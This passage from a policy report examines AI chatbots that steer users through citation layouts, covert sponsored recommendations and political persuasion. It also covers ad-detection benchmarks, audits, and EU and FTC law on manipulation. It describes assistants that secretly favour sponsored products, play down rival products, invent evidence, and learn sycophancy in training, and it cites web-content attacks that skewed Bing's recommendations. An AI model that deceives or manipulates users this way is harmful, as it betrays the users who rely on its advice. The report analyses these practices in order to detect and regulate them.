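The layout strongly affected how often people pointed at sources. They moved the cursor over sources an average of 26.7 times with the full list and 24.0 times with the sidebar, compared with about four or five times with the hidden list and the pop-up cards. This may not mean that they read more, since the cursor is more likely to cross a source that takes up space on the screen. People rarely clicked on sources, even though each conversation had at least four turns. The average was highest with the hidden list, at 0.85 clicks per person, and lowest with the pop-up cards, at 0.32, perhaps because the preview told people enough.

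Layout had little effect on how credible, relevant or useful people found the answers. He and Liu report stronger effects on what people took away. With the full list or the sidebar, people said they had learned less than with no visible sources, but this disadvantage shrank as the number of citations grew. From the figures in their statistical model, the point at which it disappeared was:

Sidebar: 1.93 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 24 citations

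Full list: 1.28 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 26 citations

He and Liu conclude that showing sources prominently helps only if there are enough of them. That is possible, but adding more citations would also give people more to check, and few people were checking them.

The sidebar was also the only layout that increased people's agreement with the policy they had researched. He and Liu suggest that keeping the sources in view may make an answer more persuasive, but the evidence for this is weak. In a model of this type, the reported effect of a layout normally describes an answer with no citations, when a sidebar would be empty. The estimated effect shrank with each added citation and would reach zero at about 32, although that decline was not statistically significant. The model also adjusted for how often people pointed at and clicked on sources. The layout itself had changed that behavior, so the model does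 not give the layout's full effect. With four layouts and nine outcomes, one or two results would also probably reach significance by chance.

Wu and colleagues tested detailed answers that added both facts and sources, so their results don't show whether the sources had any effect. A better test would give people the same one-sided answer with real links, false links or no links, and then measure their opinions.

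## Do labels, warnings and laws protect users?

Labels and advertising law protect users fairly well against ads shown in a separate box. They protect users much less against promotion written into an answer, because there may be no separate ad to label. The European Union bans manipulative AI, but only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Most shopping advice and political argument would not meet that condition. Audits by people with access to the system look more promising, because users can rarely tell from what they see on screen why an answer favours one option.

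### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion gives people reasons to weigh, while manipulation gets around their judgement. One standard philosophical account, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum applied to online services, defines manipulation as hidden influence, where the person doesn't realise that someone is steering them, or how. Other philosophers focus on influence that bypasses judgement, for example by playing on guilt or fear, which can be done openly.

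The ban in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), adds that people may notice a manipulative technique and still be unable to resist it. The Commission excludes "lawful persuasion" from the ban. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes this as influence that is transparent and respects individual autonomy.

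A labelled ad for hot sauce below a recipe is persuasion if readers understand the label, because they then know that a seller is addressing them and can discount the message. In the book-shopping experiment, fewer than half of the people who saw "Sponsored" labels reported any bias.

An assistant that secretly favours a sponsored book is manipulative under the first account, even if everything it writes is true and shoppers compare the descriptions and choose for themselves. The assistant wrote those descriptions to produce a particular choice, and shoppers who take them for impartial advice have no reason to correct for that.

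A chatbot that openly argues for a candidate is persuading people rather than deceiving them, as long as its claims are true. If it invents evidence, it is deceiving them even though it is open about its side, because this doesn't show them which claims are false. People who talked to human and AI persuaders could hardly ever tell when one was making things up.

Whether influence is manipulative does not depend on how strong it is. In the eight-week field experiment on universal basic income, one open conversation changed people's views much more than the arguments that concealed their purpose. A law against manipulation would therefore apply to different systems than a law against powerful persuasion.

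### Why labels don't fit a written answer

Disclosure rules work best when an ad has a clear beginning and end. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* instead defines commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(*x* | do(*π*), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

Influence is the probability that product *x* is recommended or chosen when a company intervenes in the system (*π*), given the user's preferences (*u*) and the conversation (*c*), minus the same probability without the intervention. In the book experiment, the figure for sponsored books was 61.2% with the intervention and 26.8% without it, so the influence was 34.4 percentage points.

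A label can show users that a sponsor was involved in an answer, but they don't see what the assistant would have recommended without the sponsor. They therefore can't tell how much to discount the advice.

The same paper divides commercial influence into four levels. The examples below show how a label becomes harder to place.

| What the company changes | Example | What a label could mark |
|---|---|---|
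| The product named | The assistant recommends one brand of treadmill | The product's name |
| The framing | A treadmill maker pays for advice to "invest in a good treadmill" | No particular phrase |
| The next step | The assistant searches one travel site and ignores its rival | A choice the user may never see |
| Preferences over time | The assistant favours a brand over many conversations | No single answer |

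The evidence for the last three levels comes mostly from demonstrations that such influence is possible, not from products known to use it.

Labeling a promoted product also doesn't reveal how an assistant plays down the alternatives. If it adds caveats to the other books or describes them flatly, as the persuasive book assistant did, those descriptions still look like honest reviews even when the promoted title is marked "Sponsored".

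Epstein's group could label every search result with the candidate it favoured because each result was a separate page with an identifiable slant. A paragraph that blends several sources has no such separate parts to label.

Some commercial influence involves no payment to the chatbot's operator. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* cites research in which manipulated web content made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a target product in a test. The paper suggests treating such attacks as a security problem and a company's preference for its own products as a competition problem, and reserving disclosure for paid promotion.

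### Software that detects ads

If companies don't label promotion, software on the user's side might find it. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on answers from search-based assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Language models had inserted ads into 1,904 of the answers, and another 4,316 had none.

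The researchers trained the detectors on one set of ads and then changed the style, as an advertiser might to avoid detection. Ads were either overt or covert, and either appealed to emotion or gave rational reasons. Covert, rational ads were generally the hardest to detect. The table shows the share of ads each detector caught in the original style and in the covert, rational style.

| Detector | Original style | Covert, same AI models | Covert, newer AI models |
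|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, word by word | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BERT, word by word | 98.3% | 94.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 97.7% | 85.5% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 93.8% | 70.9% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 92.6% | 65.1% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 46.1% | 43.0% |
| Support vector machine | 81.2% | 53.9% | 50.8% |

The last two detectors are simpler programs that would run more easily on a phone. The first five are based on language models and use context. The best of them, which labels each word or part of a word, barely lost accuracy. It could detect, for example, that a flattering adjective referred to a product's name.

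False alarms matter too, because most answers in ordinary use may contain no ad. From the paper's figures, the best detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of ad-free answers and the random forest about 5%. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers contain a covert ad written by a newer model. The results would be roughly:

- Best detector: 99 ads caught and 22 false alarms
- Random forest: 43 ads caught and 530 false alarms

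Blocking an ad is harder than detecting one because the software must remove the promotion without cutting useful advice. The best detector marked 81.8% of the ad elements (the product, the advertiser and the surrounding sales text) exactly right in the original ads, but only 69.4% in the covert ones from newer models.

The test also made detection easier than it might be in practice. Every ad named a product, and the models added each ad to a finished answer. Heineking and colleagues did not test answers that a sponsor had shaped from the start. A detector trained to find sales talk could also miss an assistant that promotes one product by describing rival products blandly.

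### Changing and inspecting the system

A more direct remedy is to withhold sponsors' identities from the system that writes recommendations. OpenAI promises this kind of separation for ChatGPT's ads. A law could make it compulsory and require auditors to check it by running the same requests with and without a sponsor's instructions.

Large effects would be easy to find. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a common approximation for the number of conversations needed in each group is:

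*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the average rate at which people choose the sponsored products and *d* is the difference between the groups. The formula gives about 33 conversations per group for the 34.4-point effect in the book experiment, and about 1,500 for a difference of 4.4 points. Auditors could reach that number cheaply by simulating shoppers, although simulated shoppers may not choose as people do.

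Another approach is to publish the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot before the user writes anything. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the American digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest requiring this for commercial models. They cite a study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts.

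Publishing the prompts would have exposed both the persuasive book assistant and the hidden arguments about basic income, since researchers created both with written instructions. It would not expose a preference that a company had trained into the model, or a bias in how the software ranks web pages. If the law covered only prompts, companies could steer users through training or ranking instead.

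Auditors could use conversation logs to find some behavior that isn't specified in the prompts. For example, the subtle version of the book assistant added caveats to other books much more often than to sponsored ones. One shopper sees too few descriptions to notice this pattern, but an auditor with thousands of conversations and a list of sponsored products could measure it. However, giving auditors the logs would reduce users' privacy, because the logs contain whatever users have confided.

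Regulators could also restrict particular sales tactics, such as praise with no factual basis or one-sided caveats. This might weaken persuasion without ending it, since the subtle assistant used several tactics less one-sidedly than the plainly persuasive version and still had about 40% of its effect. It isn't clear from the experiment which tactics a ban should cover. Restrictions on personal data would probably do little against political persuasion, since such data added very little to it in the British experiments.

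### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only when four conditions hold together:

1. A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
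2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission says that a system can violate the ban without any intention to cause harm, although Privacy World reads the guidelines as requiring one. A system can violate it even if nobody designed it to manipulate. The Commission's example is a model that learns manipulative techniques because they earn approval in training, which is close to how sycophancy develops. A chatbot that gets facts wrong by accident would usually fall outside the ban, particularly if the company has warned users and added safeguards.

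The fourth condition excludes most of the steering that experiments have measured. The covert book assistant probably meets the first three, but its users risked only a poor choice of a cheap book. The Commission considers the number of people affected relevant, but says the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant". An assistant that cost a million people €3 each would therefore be hard to prosecute under Article 5. The case would be much stronger against one that pushed people into ruinous loans.

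Hidden political persuasion is also hard to fit under the ban. In its guidelines, the Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and says wider harm to society may compound these. A voter who changes sides after months of covert argument may have suffered none of the four. The guidelines are not binding, and courts could take a broader view, but the Commission recommends interpreting the prohibitions narrowly.

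EU consumer law requires less proof than the AI Act. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities need to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, and accurate information can still be misleading if a trader presents it in a distorting way. The directive also bans search results that conceal paid placement. It therefore fits the covert book assistant better than the AI Act does, even if courts don't treat a chatbot's recommendations as search results.

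### Search-engine duties for chatbots

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires online platforms to label each ad clearly and identify the advertiser. But the Act defines a platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public, which doesn't obviously describe a private chat.

ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine brings other duties. They start four months after OpenAI receives notice, so in December 2026 for an August designation. The company must assess and reduce serious risks to elections and consumer protection, pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. If it shows ads in the EU, it must also keep a public archive of them that includes who paid for each ad and how the advertiser targeted it.

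The archive would help researchers study labelled ads, but the Act defines an ad as something a service presents in return for payment. The archive would therefore not show when a company favours its own products or when sellers plant claims on web pages for chatbots to find. The duty to assess risks is broader and could cover both, but the company itself makes the first assessment.

It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Act describes a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. That description fits answers based on retrieved pages better than answers the model writes from its training alone.

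### Deceptive advertising in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. In 2013, FTC staff told search companies that users must be able to distinguish ads from other results, whatever form search takes. In 2015, the FTC explained that an ad disguised as independent content can be deceptive even if every claim about the product is true.

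A company whose chatbot secretly recommended sponsors' products would therefore probably also break American law, even without proof of significant harm. This would be harder to detect than a missing ad label, because a regulator would need internal records or a careful audit to show that a sponsor had influenced an ordinary-looking recommendation.

The FTC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned companies' claims about their products. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF list actions over a supposed robot lawyer, a tool for detecting AI-written text and a weapons scanner. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the agency has since cut back enforcement over what AI products can do. The agency also took the rare step of cancelling its settlement with Rytr, a writing assistant that it had accused of generating detailed fake reviews.

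### The proposed rule on political bias

On 1 July, after a 2–0 vote, the FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement that would apply the law on deception to political slant in AI answers. The agency argues that AI companies may deceive consumers by distorting answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), it gives the example of a model secretly trained to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. The FTC also warns that obeying a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act, would be no defence.

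Companies could avoid liability by telling users about the model's aims, but they would have to do so repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). The evidence on such notices is mixed. A warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, but the warning and labels in the book experiment had no clear effect.

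Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final policy statement by early December. Even a final statement would have limited force. According to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give.

### Objections and replies

AI companies have said little publicly about the proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and Google declined to comment. The detailed objections come from lawyers and civil liberties groups.

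The main technical objection is that the FTC has no unaltered, neutral model to protect. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that developers have to choose which answers to reward before a model becomes useful, so every chatbot reflects human judgements. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), from the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the agency misunderstands how companies build AI systems.

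This objection is strong against a general standard of political accuracy but weaker against rules on hidden advertising. An auditor can remove a sponsor's instruction and compare the chatbot's answers to see what the instruction added, even though the unsponsored version may have biases of its own. The auditor can't remove all of a developer's choices in the same way, because the chatbot would no longer work.

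The three groups also argue, in objection, that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its system writes, much as it protects a newspaper's editorial decisions. They warn that a future FTC could use the same power against answers about vaccines or climate science. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from an American think tank, instead treats the integrity of AI answers as a consumer-protection issue because people rely on those answers for financial, legal and medical decisions.

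The groups also point out that the FTC cites no survey showing that consumers expect AI companies to aim for accuracy above all. YouGov found low trust in AI assistants, but this does not necessarily support the groups' argument, because people can doubt that a chatbot is reliable without suspecting that its developer has slanted it on purpose.

American courts generally allow the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about products. A statement that a company paid for a recommendation fits that description much better than a developer's account of its own ideology. A rule that required disclosure only of payments would also let companies keep funding free chatbots with labelled ads.
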